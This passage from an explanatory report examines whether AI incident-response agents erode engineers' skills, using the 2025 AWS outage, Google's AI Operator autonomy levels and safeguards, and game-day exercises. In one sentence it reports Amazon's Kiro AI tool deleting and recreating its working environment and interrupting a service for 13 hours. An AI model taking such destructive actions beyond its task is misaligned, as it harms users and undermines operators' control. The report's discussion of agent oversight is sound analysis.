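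The next plan should have refilled it. But Howard explained that with every update, the Enactor also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, in case engineers needed to go back, and its code couldn't handle a missing plan. As a result, no copy of the Enactor could make any further changes. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about the talk, lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure, including the multiple copies, the clean-up and the ability to go back to an earlier plan. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable.

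Hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the others. AWS dates the diagnosis to 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the outage began, while Amazon gave 12:26 in its running updates. The engineers had practised for DNS updates stopping, but many of their tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. By 1:15 they had the key tools working again with temporary fixes, and by 2:25 they had restored the addresses.

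AWS did not describe the engineers' reasoning, so what they needed to know at each step has to be inferred from what they did. Here they had to work out what reaching DynamoDB depended on, and what their own tools depended on. An engineer who knew only the first would have found the cause but then tried to use a tool that didn't work.

### A backlog that kept itself going

Fixing DynamoDB did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, runs them on a very large number of physical machines. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Existing virtual servers kept running through the outage, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

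When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across all the machines. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them, and it queued them again. As a hypothetical example, suppose it can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 400 in four minutes. If 10,000 are waiting, most will expire before their turn, and if each expired attempt goes back in the queue, the manager can stay busy indefinitely and renew very few leases.

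AWS wrote that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation, and that its engineers took care not to cause further problems. After trying several measures that AWS did not name, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, and began restarting selected hosts that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, so new lease attempts could finish in time, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

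The engineers needed to know how overloaded systems behave to do this. Limiting work means refusing requests from customers who are already angry, which makes sense only to someone who understands that the queue itself has become the problem. AWS didn't explain why the engineers restarted only some hosts at first. Restarting them all together might have produced another rush of renewals, so they were probably testing the remedy on a few first.

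There was no procedure for the EC2 problem, but the type of failure was not new. It was a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a study by Huang and colleagues of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which repeated requests kept the overload going more than half the time. At least four of fifteen major AWS outages in a decade were of this type. The paper also describes a Slack outage in February 2022, in which a cache supplied less data than usual and the database took on the extra requests, then became too overloaded for the cache to refill. Palcuie's lost cache at Anthropic was similar, and an engineer who had seen either incident would have had a head start on the EC2 problem.

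### Switching off a safeguard

New virtual servers could now start, but many had no working connection because the system that sends them their network settings had its own backlog. This caused problems for the Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that regularly tests its servers and removes any that fail. The load balancer brought new servers into use before their settings had arrived. Their test results alternated between failing and passing, so it kept removing them and putting them back.

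All this switching overloaded the testing system. Its delays triggered an automatic failover, which is meant to move traffic away from a group of data centres that has failed. The failover took healthy servers out of service, leaving some customers with too few to carry their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned the automatic failover off, which brought the healthy servers back and stopped the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

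The engineers had to recognise that the test results were wrong and the servers were fine. They also had to accept the risk that, with the failover off, customers' traffic would keep going to any data centre that really did fail. AWS didn't say why nearly three hours passed between detecting the problem and turning off the failover. The engineers may have spent that time finding the cause or deciding whether it was safe to act.

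The DynamoDB team made a similar decision with even less information. According to Howard, it had finished switching off the Planner and Enactor worldwide by 5:38 a.m. The engineers knew that two processes had interfered with each other but not exactly how, and the same thing could have happened in any region at any moment. The shutdown was safe because the existing addresses would keep working, and DynamoDB installs capacity far enough ahead to go days without changes.

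The engineers also had to consider how a fix might make things worse. After the servers recovered, the engineers kept limits on new requests until 11:23 a.m. and then removed them gradually over more than two hours. This caution is needed even with a written procedure. In February 2017, an AWS engineer following an established playbook mistyped one input and removed many more servers than intended (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, 2017).

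### What routine incidents teach

The recovery required at least five abilities. AWS did not report how its engineers acquired them, so the last column is a judgement based on how often ordinary work would require each one.

| Ability | Example from the outage | Where engineers probably learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alarms | Finding the one that named the cause | Routine incidents, though few produce hundreds of alarms |
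| Tracing dependencies | Linking failures across AWS to one DNS record | Routine incidents and design work |
| Recognising an overload that sustains itself | Limiting work and restarting hosts | Earlier large outages, reviews of them and load testing |
| Judging when to stop automation | Turning off failover and freezing DNS updates | Design work, above all |
| Foreseeing the harm a fix could do | Removing request limits gradually | Routine mitigations, and mistakes |

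Sylvain Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, designed a prototype system there in 2012 that could repair itself, and he likes the new AI tools. But in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026), he argues that routine incidents are where responders safely develop a feel for how their systems behave and fail.

He is probably right about sorting alarms and tracing dependencies. An engineer who has followed fifty small failures through a system knows which services call which and what the logs look like on a normal night. Small incidents are much less useful for learning about overload. Most small backlogs clear by themselves once someone fixes the cause, so an engineer who has seen only those might reasonably have expected EC2 to recover by itself after DynamoDB returned, and waited. More routine practice could even have strengthened that expectation.

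If an AI agent took over AWS's routine incidents, the engineers would not immediately lose all the skills and knowledge they used that night, because those who design the systems would still learn which parts can safely be stopped. Losing practice at routine diagnosis would still matter, since it is hard to spot unusual behaviour without knowing what is usual, but nobody has measured how much that practice contributes to handling rare failures.

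Design knowledge can go out of date as systems change. After the outage, the DynamoDB team built a mathematical model of the DNS software and found that the original design had been correct. Small later changes had introduced the fault.

The team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to build the model and compare it with the running code. It also helped them reconstruct the sequence of events from three very large log files. It pointed to the first failure it found, at 11:49:33 p.m., but the engineers knew that the outage had begun at 11:48, so this was an effect of the fault and not its cause. The assistant still narrowed the search considerably, and Howard noted that it doesn't get tired, as people do at three in the morning.

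Engineers can learn a great deal from large outages, but they can't count on experiencing one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure that spread to other services in September 2015, ten years before this one. AWS teams share their internal reviews so that others can learn from them. Exercises that imitate such failures may also help, although the DynamoDB team's own practice had assumed a working Enactor. AWS is now building tests of EC2's lease recovery under load, but these will check the software and won't give engineers practice.

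### Did departures slow the recovery?

Within days, some journalists were blaming Amazon's staff cuts. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* linked the long recovery to the loss of hundreds of AWS jobs in July 2025, shortly after chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that AI would take over some of their work. The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs* made the same argument. Both relied on an article in The Register by Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS. Quinn reported that many senior engineers had left and suggested that the company had lost knowledge of how its systems fail.

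This is plausible, since several of the abilities in the table come from years of experience. But AWS didn't mention staffing in its summary, and the timeline doesn't settle the question. The engineers found the DNS fault in under an hour, despite the flood of alarms and, according to Howard, long machine-generated identifiers in the plans that slowed them down further. Most of the outage came after the DNS repair, while they worked through backlogs.

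The missing EC2 procedure could support either side. Perhaps nobody at AWS had seen the lease manager collapse before, in which case veterans would also have had to improvise. Or perhaps someone had seen it, never wrote it down and then left the company. Deciding between these would require knowing who responded, how long they had worked on the system and how long AWS had taken to recover from similar failures before the cuts.

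Even if departures slowed the recovery, the cause would be the loss of skilled engineers, not skill fade. Those who stayed may have been as skilled as before. A company can lose expertise this way without using AI for any of its incidents.

Later reports about Amazon concern different outages. Several Amazon engineers said in March 2026 that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, according to an article based on Financial Times reporting and reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused its recent outages. The same article describes an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, deleted and recreated the environment it was working on and interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. In the December incident an AI tool broke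 a service, which is not evidence that the people who repaired it had lost any skill.

### Has any company blamed lost practice?

The best opportunity to find such a case came in November 2026, when a series of outages in the United States stopped flights, email and banking services. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed companies for replacing experienced developers with AI-written code. Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, quotes Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, as saying that fewer and fewer people understand what the code is doing. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, lists the more ordinary causes that the organisations gave: a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug.

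Microsoft published the most detailed account, describing an outage that cut off email for almost 24 hours from 12 November. A defect introduced in July made some of the gateway servers that handle incoming connections freeze under heavy load. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers, which then froze too. Engineers at first treated the problem as a surge in traffic and took three hours to determine that the cause was the number of servers out of action, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Claude had made a similar mistake about the lost cache. When the engineers brought servers back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports.

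In internal memos that Reuters obtained, Microsoft's managers gave an explanation for those three hours other than weakened diagnostic skill. Amanda Silver, a vice-president, wrote that responders had worked in a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several systems and more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, according to Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*. The report Microsoft published on 20 November named the defect, reduced capacity, a shift in traffic and peak demand as contributing factors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause.

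Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* asked whether companies that use AI to write code are losing the understanding they need to repair their own systems, but acknowledged there was no proof of this in Microsoft's case. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help its engineers interpret diagnostic data, and aims to resolve future outages worldwide within an hour. If the agents work, its engineers will get less practice at interpreting that data, which took them three hours in November.

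By early December 2026, no company appeared to have published a review attributing an outage, or a slow recovery, to responders who had lost practice because of AI tools. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies write these reviews mainly about technical causes, and few would want to tell customers their engineers were out of practice. Smaller failures may never get a public review. AWS promises one only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, and in July 2026 the October 2025 outage was still the newest on its list.

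A reviewer also couldn't easily recognise skill fade, because incident records don't measure skill. For each serious incident, companies could at least record when the responders had last diagnosed a failure without an agent. After enough incidents, they could check whether responders with less recent practice took longer, much as Ebbatson did with pilots' landings.

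## Google's case against preserving manual incident skills

Google has come close to taking the view that engineers are losing only skills that nobody will need. In 2026 some of its engineers wrote that attempting to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". If nobody will need the skills, companies have no reason to track lost practice or pay for exercises that replace it. In 2016, however, Google had published a warning about losing much the same skills.

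### The warning of 2016 and the new position

Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the work of the engineers who keep its services running, whom it calls site reliability engineers, or SREs. Its chapter on automation cites Bainbridge's paper and the Air France 447 crash, and repeats her warning that operators who no longer run a system themselves can't take over when its automation fails. A footnote gives this as a reason for regular drills.

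The chapter also pointed out that software may eventually stop offering a way to do a job by hand, even though people assume they can always go back to it. When that happens, having practiced the manual method doesn't help. Google was not arguing against automation, as many of its services had long ago become too large to run by hand. The chapter's ideal was a system that needs neither an operator nor separate automation to look after it.

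*AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues that Google released in May 2026, goes further and calls for SREs to stop responding to incidents directly. They would instead become "architects of AI safety", who set limits on what agents may do, check the data used to evaluate them and oversee their behaviour.

Few people would dispute Papapanagiotou and colleagues' remark about manual skills if "manual intervention" means only carrying out a fix by hand, such as typing the commands that move traffic away from a failing data centre. Bainbridge also separated controlling a process by hand from diagnosing its faults. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a move away from incident response as a whole, and none of the tasks they list for the new role involves diagnosing a live failure. Their remark is one item in a list of challenges, and they offer no evidence that preserving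 the skills does harm.

### How Google lets an agent act

Google grades its systems by how much of an incident they handle without a person. Software does the monitoring at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Works through problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
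| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The agent in the invented payments failure would be at L2, because it proposes undoing a release and waits for the engineer's approval. An L3 agent may act alone, but only in specific, well-defined situations. An L4 system would plan a series of actions, watch their effects and change the plan if they didn't work, even in incidents that no simple playbook covers.

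Google's AI Operator agent is the first responder to production alerts. It runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, and chooses a mitigation. In critical operations it works at L2, so an engineer has to accept its suggestion. In minor incidents it works at L3 and acts by itself. If the alert hasn't cleared after a set time, it investigates again and looks for another fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often it was right.

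AI Operator can't change anything in production directly. It sends each request to a second program, which does a dry run of the action, confirms that it relates to an open incident and checks for conflicts with other ongoing actions. If AI Operator asks to act alone while the risk is high or the system is behaving abnormally, this program downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval. Engineers also have what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause everything agents are doing, block new actions, or withdraw L3 permission across the company.

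When AI Operator can't find the root cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer and posts its full investigation history in the engineers' incident management tool. The engineer can continue from where AI Operator stopped.

### What the 10% and 44% measured

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two reductions in mean time to mitigate, the average time to stop harm to users, but neither is a result for AI Operator.

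The 10% reduction came from Incident Hypothesis, a tool that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Google measured this reduction with an A/B test that compared incidents with and without the tool. The reduction of roughly 44% came from Investigation Dashboards, which show the relevant graphs, similar past incidents and playbook extracts on one screen and run automated checks that product teams have written. That figure covers only "supported incidents", a term the paper doesn't define. If teams wrote checks mainly for their most common failures, the figure applies mainly to familiar incidents. The paper also doesn't explain what Google compared the dashboards with.

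Both figures show that engineers stopped the harm sooner when software helped them investigate. Neither measures how well an agent does alone, or how well the engineers would now do without help.

Google's results need some caution even as measures of speed. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, an earlier Google report by Davidovič, used simulations to show that mean time to mitigate is poorly suited to judging whether a change has improved anything. One simulation shortened incidents by 10%, and the average did not reliably show it, according to a summary by jabenninghoff, who has worked with data on security incidents. Recovery times vary enormously, and a long one may mean a hard incident handled well or an easy one handled badly, a point that Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) attributes to the engineer John Allspaw. Google has far more incidents than most companies, so its test may have been large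 enough to detect a 10% change, but the paper reporting it gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error.

Fading skills could also have made the 10% look larger. If the same engineers had the tool in only some incidents, those who had come to rely on it would be slower without it, and the tool would appear more useful. Budzyń and colleagues raised the same possibility about trials of AI in colonoscopy.

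### Why the loss might not matter

Google's case for letting these skills go begins with the volume of work. Its developers are aiming for up to four times as many code changes, and more changes create more chances for failure. Malesevic and Heiser added in *AI in SRE*, a post announcing the paper, that the company's systems now involve more varied hardware, a larger range of products and more regulatory requirements. Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady, so it can't hire four times as many engineers.

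Growth on that scale could even leave engineers with as much practice as before. Suppose the invented team's incidents increase in proportion to its code, from 24 a month to 96. If an agent diagnoses three quarters of them, 24 remain, and each of the eight engineers still gets three. But Google doesn't seem to be planning for this. Matt Zelesko, who leads its SRE teams, expects their engineers to be on call much less than they are today.

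Some current methods may also stop working. Undoing a release is a standard mitigation, but if dozens of other changes have followed, it may also remove a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather switch off the faulty feature or have AI write a small patch. A company that drilled its engineers in undoing releases might be training them for systems it no longer runs.

Engineers have also lost skills before without anyone missing them. Google's engineers once switched its advertising databases to a standby copy by hand, which took 30 to 90 minutes each time. When the team moved the databases onto Borg, the software that assigns Google's programs to machines, it had to expect several switches a week and keep the downtime for each under 30 seconds. In 2009 it completed a program that met this limit 95% of the time. Routine operational work fell by 95%. Those engineers have presumably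 forgotten some of the manual procedure, but nobody would want them to practise it, because no person could do it in 30 seconds.

Murphy (2025) asked reliability engineers in the talk *What do we do, now that we're happy?* whether losing operational skill is "like long division? Or like surgery?" Most people can get by without long division because they have calculators, but a surgeon who has stopped operating can't safely take over halfway through an operation. Murphy, who used to work at Google, also suspects that people in every specialism overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

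Murphy may well be right about incident response. Novel failures are a problem for out-of-practice engineers only if agents can't handle them, and Google defines L4 agents as ones that can. Among his reasons for taking the idea seriously, Murphy cited gold-medal results in the mathematical olympiad and a chart by the research group METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has risen steeply since his talk. He also listed objections, including Utkarsh Kanwat's that 95% accuracy is not enough when an agent has to be right many times in a row. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. But an agent that checks whether the alert has cleared and tries again if it hasn't, as AI Operator does, can recover from some of its mistakes.

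Safeguards may also protect users better than an expert who approves each action. An expert may follow the agent's mistake, as people did in the nursing experiment, or approve requests without reading them properly. A program that blocks traffic from moving to a data centre without enough spare capacity applies the same rule at any hour. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) explain in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* that Google's agents also choose from a limited list of standard mitigations, such as restarting a program or adding capacity. They describe human approval as important "at the moment" and expect that to change as confidence in the agents grows.

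### When the agent can't explain the failure

Engineers could safely forget how to switch databases by hand because they were following a fixed procedure that a program could do better. Great Circle (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on incident management, agrees that engineers have lost some knowledge with each generation of automation and that the loss has usually been worth it. Its counterexample is the auto-scaler, a program that adds servers as traffic grows and works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. One day it starts so many servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, and the auto-scaler tries again. To stop this, engineers need to understand how the service behaves as it scales, which they haven't had to think about for years.

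The example is general and has no data behind it, and Great Circle sells help with incidents. Still, Amazon's engineers faced a similar self-sustaining overload in October 2025. Losing the ability to carry out a known procedure is more like losing long division, while losing the ability to explain unexpected behaviour is more like losing surgical skill. Nearly all of Google's examples of successful automation involve known procedures, so they provide little evidence about diagnosis.

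Google still relies on people for diagnosis. Under its definitions, people handle novel situations at every level below L4, and AI Operator works at L2 and L3. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to take the routine incidents so that engineers can concentrate on novel and complex problems. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement, and the paper doesn't explain how engineers will stay able to solve those problems.

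The investigation history should help an engineer who takes over catch up quickly, because it shows what AI Operator examined, ruled out and changed. But it can't restore diagnostic skills she has lost. It may also lead her to skip whatever AI Operator wrongly ruled out, as practitioners at Westermo warned about their own test-failure agent.

The automatic downgrade also requests human approval when sound judgement is hardest, because it takes effect when the risk is high or the system is behaving abnormally. An engineer who has seen only a few such requests could easily approve one because it looks like the routine fixes that went well.

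Safeguards can stop an agent from making things worse, but they can't identify the cause of an incident. When Claude blamed Anthropic's lost cache on a lack of capacity, it proposed adding servers. That proposal might well have passed every check in Google's system, because adding servers is safe and addresses an open incident, but it would not have fixed the fault. People also have to imagine a danger before they can write a rule against it. Google's 2016 chapter describes a large storage system that engineers had set up to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, another automated program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine was empty and safe to wipe, and it erased all the data. Google had copies elsewhere, so the loss wasn't permanent.

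In a very bad outage, engineers might press the Red Button and have to repair the system with no agent acting for them. Agents could presumably still help investigate, unless the outage had disabled them too. Malesevic and Heiser require SRE agents to have automated or manual backups. A manual backup is only useful if somebody can still do the work. They also require the company's emergency plans to cover AI failures.

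### Who will know the right answer

Google also needs human expertise to decide how far to trust its agents. It tests them on past incidents for which it has recorded the correct mitigation, and it grades these records Bronze, Silver or Gold. Simple automatic rules produce the Bronze records, software produces the Silver ones, and human experts verify the Gold ones, which Google uses to calibrate the Silver. Every night Google tests its agents on recent incidents. Another model grades their reasoning, and a fix passes only if it exactly matches the record, including the program version. An agent moves up to L3 or L4 only after sustained success against the Gold records, so its permission to act alone depends on people who know what the right action was.

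Much of that knowledge now takes little effort to collect. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests what the mitigation was, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. She can do this reliably because she has just dealt with the incident. If an agent resolves the incident alone, nobody has that first-hand knowledge, and a reviewer has to judge afterwards whether the fix was right or only relieved a symptom. Reviewers who seldom diagnose anything might accept more of the plausible mistakes. Agents would then score well against less accurate records, and Google might not notice.

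Nobody has shown this happening, though Murphy also listed AI training data among the things that deskilling would affect. Google has a partial defence, because its experts regularly review a varied sample of incidents by hand. These reviews could also keep the experts in practice if they had to work out the cause from the saved data before seeing the agent's answer. Accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion would give them much less practice.

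Incident reviews raise a similar problem. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a cycle in which Gemini, Google's AI model, drafts incident reviews and Google then trains it on past reviews. Palcuie found that Claude's drafts tend to settle on a single cause. Unless someone who understands the incident corrects such drafts, the next model will learn to repeat their mistakes.

Google's current experts mostly learned by doing the work that agents are taking over. Google once had new SREs prepare new clusters of machines for use, because the task showed them how a service worked inside, but it later automated that task. Murphy expects companies to favour senior engineers and to want any juniors they hire to be ready sooner. Palcuie describes the same unsolved learning problem at Anthropic.

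In *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, a Google podcast episode from May 2026, the host asked Zelesko how engineers would keep these skills sharp. He replied that they should still know the production systems, but that this knowledge might be "abstracted up a few levels", and that AI could teach them how the systems fit together. He also expects engineers to become generalists, each covering more systems in less depth. He said that when Google moved its teams onto common tools, an engineer who supported YouTube could also support Workspace, Google's office software.

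AI may well be a good teacher, but the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who did well by asking it about concepts did so while solving a problem themselves. An AI explanation that an engineer reads between incidents has the weakness that Bainbridge saw in classroom teaching.

Zelesko put more weight on experience a year earlier, when he said in Google's June 2025 episode *The One With the Future of SRE and Matt Zelesko* that SRE would "never get out of the operations business", because running the systems informs everything else SREs do. In 2026 he still wanted engineers to retain some of this knowledge and a person to be involved in mitigation, but he now looks forward to organising teams around something other than being on call. That would be hard to reconcile with the minimum on-call frequency that Google's 2016 book recommends.

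### Does designing safeguards keep engineers in practice?

If engineers stop responding to incidents, they would have to learn much of what they need to know by designing the safeguards. There is some reason to think they could, since Google's 2016 chapter notes in a footnote that engineers who automate a process come to understand it deeply. To decide when an agent may move traffic, they have to know how much spare capacity each data centre has, what depends on it and what happens if two agents act at once. Such knowledge probably helped Amazon's engineers judge that they could safely stop their DNS software.

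Designing safeguards doesn't teach an engineer everything she needs during an incident. A designer usually has plenty of time to work out what might go wrong, whereas an on-call engineer has to work back quickly from symptoms to causes, and designing rules gives her little practice at that. The benefit also goes mainly to whoever builds the safeguard. An engineer who inherits it five years later, or who asks an AI to write it from a specification, may understand it no better than any other program.

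Google's experience with preparing new clusters suggests that designers also need to stay close to the running service. At first, the teams that ran the services wrote and maintained the automation for preparing clusters. To save time, many of them handed the job of running it to a separate team. That team had to deal with faults in the automation but lacked expertise in the services, and over a thousand changes a day were affecting the systems involved. The team missed new steps and the automation deteriorated, but it took a while for the work to slow down noticeably. Google then made the service teams responsible for the automation again, and by its own account the process stayed reliable as the number of services grew.

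An SRE group that designs limits for agents but rarely handles incidents could end up like that separate team. The group's rules would reflect how the services worked when its members last ran them. The risk is smaller if the designers still handle some incidents, but then they are practising the manual skills that Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider counterproductive to preserve.

Google could test, with the same method it used to evaluate Incident Hypothesis, whether those skills are worth keeping. It could randomly select some teams and withhold AI Operator from their minor incidents for a year, so that their engineers diagnosed those incidents unaided. It could then give the same staged failures, including some that the agent gets wrong, to those engineers and to engineers on the other teams, and compare how many each group solved.

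## Game days and simulated incidents

Staged failures like the ones Google could use in such a test are also the remedy people most often suggest for lost practice. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a simulated or deliberately caused failure. Companies have run game days for more than twenty years, mainly to find weaknesses in their systems. Using them to replace practice lost to AI agents is a newer idea, and an exercise that exposes software weaknesses well may still give engineers little practice in diagnosis.

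### How the exercises run

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of a talk he gave, describes it as causing large-scale faults across critical systems. Amazon first announced the scale of the exercise to the whole company, such as the loss of a data centre. Teams usually had a few months to prepare, but they didn't know which data centre would fail or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power to a real building and let the systems fail. Engineers received a notification through the normal channels and followed their usual procedures. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute, and the organisers posed as building staff and phoned the operations staff with updates. The exercises often exposed faults that nobody notices until something else breaks. A team might discover, for example,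 that the monitoring tools it needed for the recovery had gone down too.

Google's site reliability engineers started a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. They had noticed that emergencies are much easier to analyse when they aren't real, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual exercise that lasts several days and involves hundreds of engineers. The organisers keep out key staff, experts and leaders so that others have to manage without them. In one kind of test, a whole team is out of contact for 72 hours.

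An early DiRT exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations to avoid the outage, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters as well. The outage also disrupted the login systems, locking most teams out of their workstations. In another test, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it in the next drill, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40.

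DiRT has caused accidental outages and cost Google revenue, so the organisers limit the damage. If a service's owners know it would fail a test, the organisers exempt it and count it as having failed. A command centre watches all the tests and can stop them.

The "Wheel of Misfortune" lets teams practice handling incidents without breaking anything. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, describes it as a role-playing game that teams ideally play every week. A game master chooses two engineers to be on call and announces an alert. The players say what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see. The scenario may be a past outage that newer colleagues missed, or an imagined failure in a feature about to launch. If the players want help from another team, the game master plays that team. A game lasts 30 to 60 minutes, while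 the rest of the team watches.

In the invented payments failure, the error rate is just as high on servers running the old version as on the others, but players learn this only if they think to ask the game master. Google also advises game masters to steer players away from false leads, but doing so too soon removes the part of the game most like diagnosis.

Teams can also inject faults into live systems on a smaller scale than Amazon's GameDay. Engineers choose a fault, such as a stopped server or a slow connection, predict its effect, apply it to part of the system and undo it if it starts to harm users. John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote in ACM Queue that he preferred live systems to test copies because a copy differs from the real system in ways that make the result uncertain. Nothing bad happens if a copy fails to recover, either, so engineers may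 overlook their own assumptions.

Every three months, Google's Search engineers run a similar exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before they gradually damage a working system, they ask everyone to predict how it will react and why. Then they compare the predictions with what happens. Engineers don't get this check when they approve an agent's proposal.

### What engineers practise

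The table is a judgement based on how each exercise runs. It uses the steps of an ordinary incident: triage, examining evidence, forming and testing hypotheses, mitigation and review. All four exercises can end with a review.

| Exercise | What engineers mainly practise | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's GameDay | Triage, mitigation and working with other teams | Finding the original cause, which is soon obvious when a building has lost power |
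| Google's DiRT | The same, without the usual experts and while tired | Finding the original cause, in the large tests |
| Wheel of Misfortune | Forming hypotheses and choosing evidence to test them | Finding that evidence in real tools, and carrying out a mitigation |
| Fault injection | Predicting how the system behaves and reading measurements | Working back from an alert to an unknown cause |

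Large exercises sometimes produce a real mystery by accident. Google once turned off a data centre and found that many of its machines wouldn't come back on. Engineers took a full night and a day to discover that the network had run out of the temporary addresses it assigns to machines. Google also broke the network in São Paulo and found that this had cut links in Mexico, because of a dependency nobody knew about. Surprises like these are probably the best practice in diagnosis that a game day offers, but organisers can't schedule them.

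After a major AWS outage, Allspaw wrote on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that GameDay drills don't really exercise the mental load of troubleshooting real failures. He asked whether anyone could design general drills that teach people to make sense of an unfamiliar failure. One of Google's training classes comes fairly close. Students imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared, and they have to work out how the service functions by tracing a request through it. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to find another route into the system, which shows them that their first picture was too narrow. The class teaches students to build a mental model and question it, but it involves no failure or time pressure.

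Game days and simulated incidents predate AI operations agents. A company that repeats its old game day with an agent running may end up testing the agent, while its engineers practise only approving proposals. Great Circle therefore recommends an exercise in which the AI tools are down and engineers must investigate a production problem by hand. It also recommends testing both whether people understand the system and whether they follow the process.

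### An exercise for a team that relies on an agent

The eight engineers at the hypothetical online shop could run such an exercise in a morning. Two organise it, and the other six work in pairs. Each pair has its own copy of the shop, with artificial customers placing orders, and the organisers record the screens and conversations. Each pair plays three rounds, in an order that differs between pairs, and has the agent in two of them. The organisers warn everyone that the agent may be wrong, but don't say when.

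For each round, the organisers write down the real cause, a safe mitigation and the observation that would rule out the most tempting wrong answer. They also keep their own commands out of the change record so that the pairs can't find the cause there.

In the round where the agent is right, the organisers stop the program that sends the shop's confirmation emails. The agent reports that the program has stopped and proposes restarting it. The pair should check the program's log and approve the restart. Without a round like this, engineers would learn to reject whatever the agent proposes during an exercise, which is not a useful habit in a real incident.

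In the round without the agent, an alert reports that checkout takes six seconds instead of one. The organisers have added a five-second delay to the address lookup service. The checkout servers are almost idle, which suggests they are waiting for something else, perhaps the database or one of the services that checkout calls. Product pages use the same database and load normally, so the database is an unlikely cause. A record of how long each call takes then points to the address lookup service. The pair turns the lookup off, customers type their addresses in full, and checkout takes a second again.

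In the round where the agent is wrong, the organisers release a new version to all three sign-in servers, then give one of them an old database password, so one sign-in in three fails. They write the agent's message themselves, in its usual format, because they can't rely on a real agent to make the mistake the exercise needs. The message attributes the errors to the release, which happened two minutes before they began, and proposes undoing it.

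Every factual statement in that message is true, but the diagnosis is wrong. To see this, the pair has to count the failures on each server. All three servers run the new version, but every failure comes from one of them. The right response is to reject the proposal and take that server out of use. If the pair undoes the release instead, the errors continue, and the organisers can see how quickly the pair drops the agent's explanation. A later session could use a message whose evidence doesn't match the logs, to test whether engineers check the agent's claims.

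The organisers should record three things. The time to the first correct hypothesis runs from the alert until somebody names the real cause, even as a guess. The evidence consulted is the list of logs and graphs the pair opened, in order. The actions rejected are the fixes the pair considered and turned down, with reasons. Recovery time alone would mislead them, because a pair that restarts everything may restore the service without knowing what was wrong. One pair's record might look like this:

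| | Agent right | Agent off | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct hypothesis | 3 min | 16 min | 21 min |
| Evidence consulted | Email program's log | Checkout graphs, database graphs, product pages, call times | Release record, sign-in log, later errors by server |
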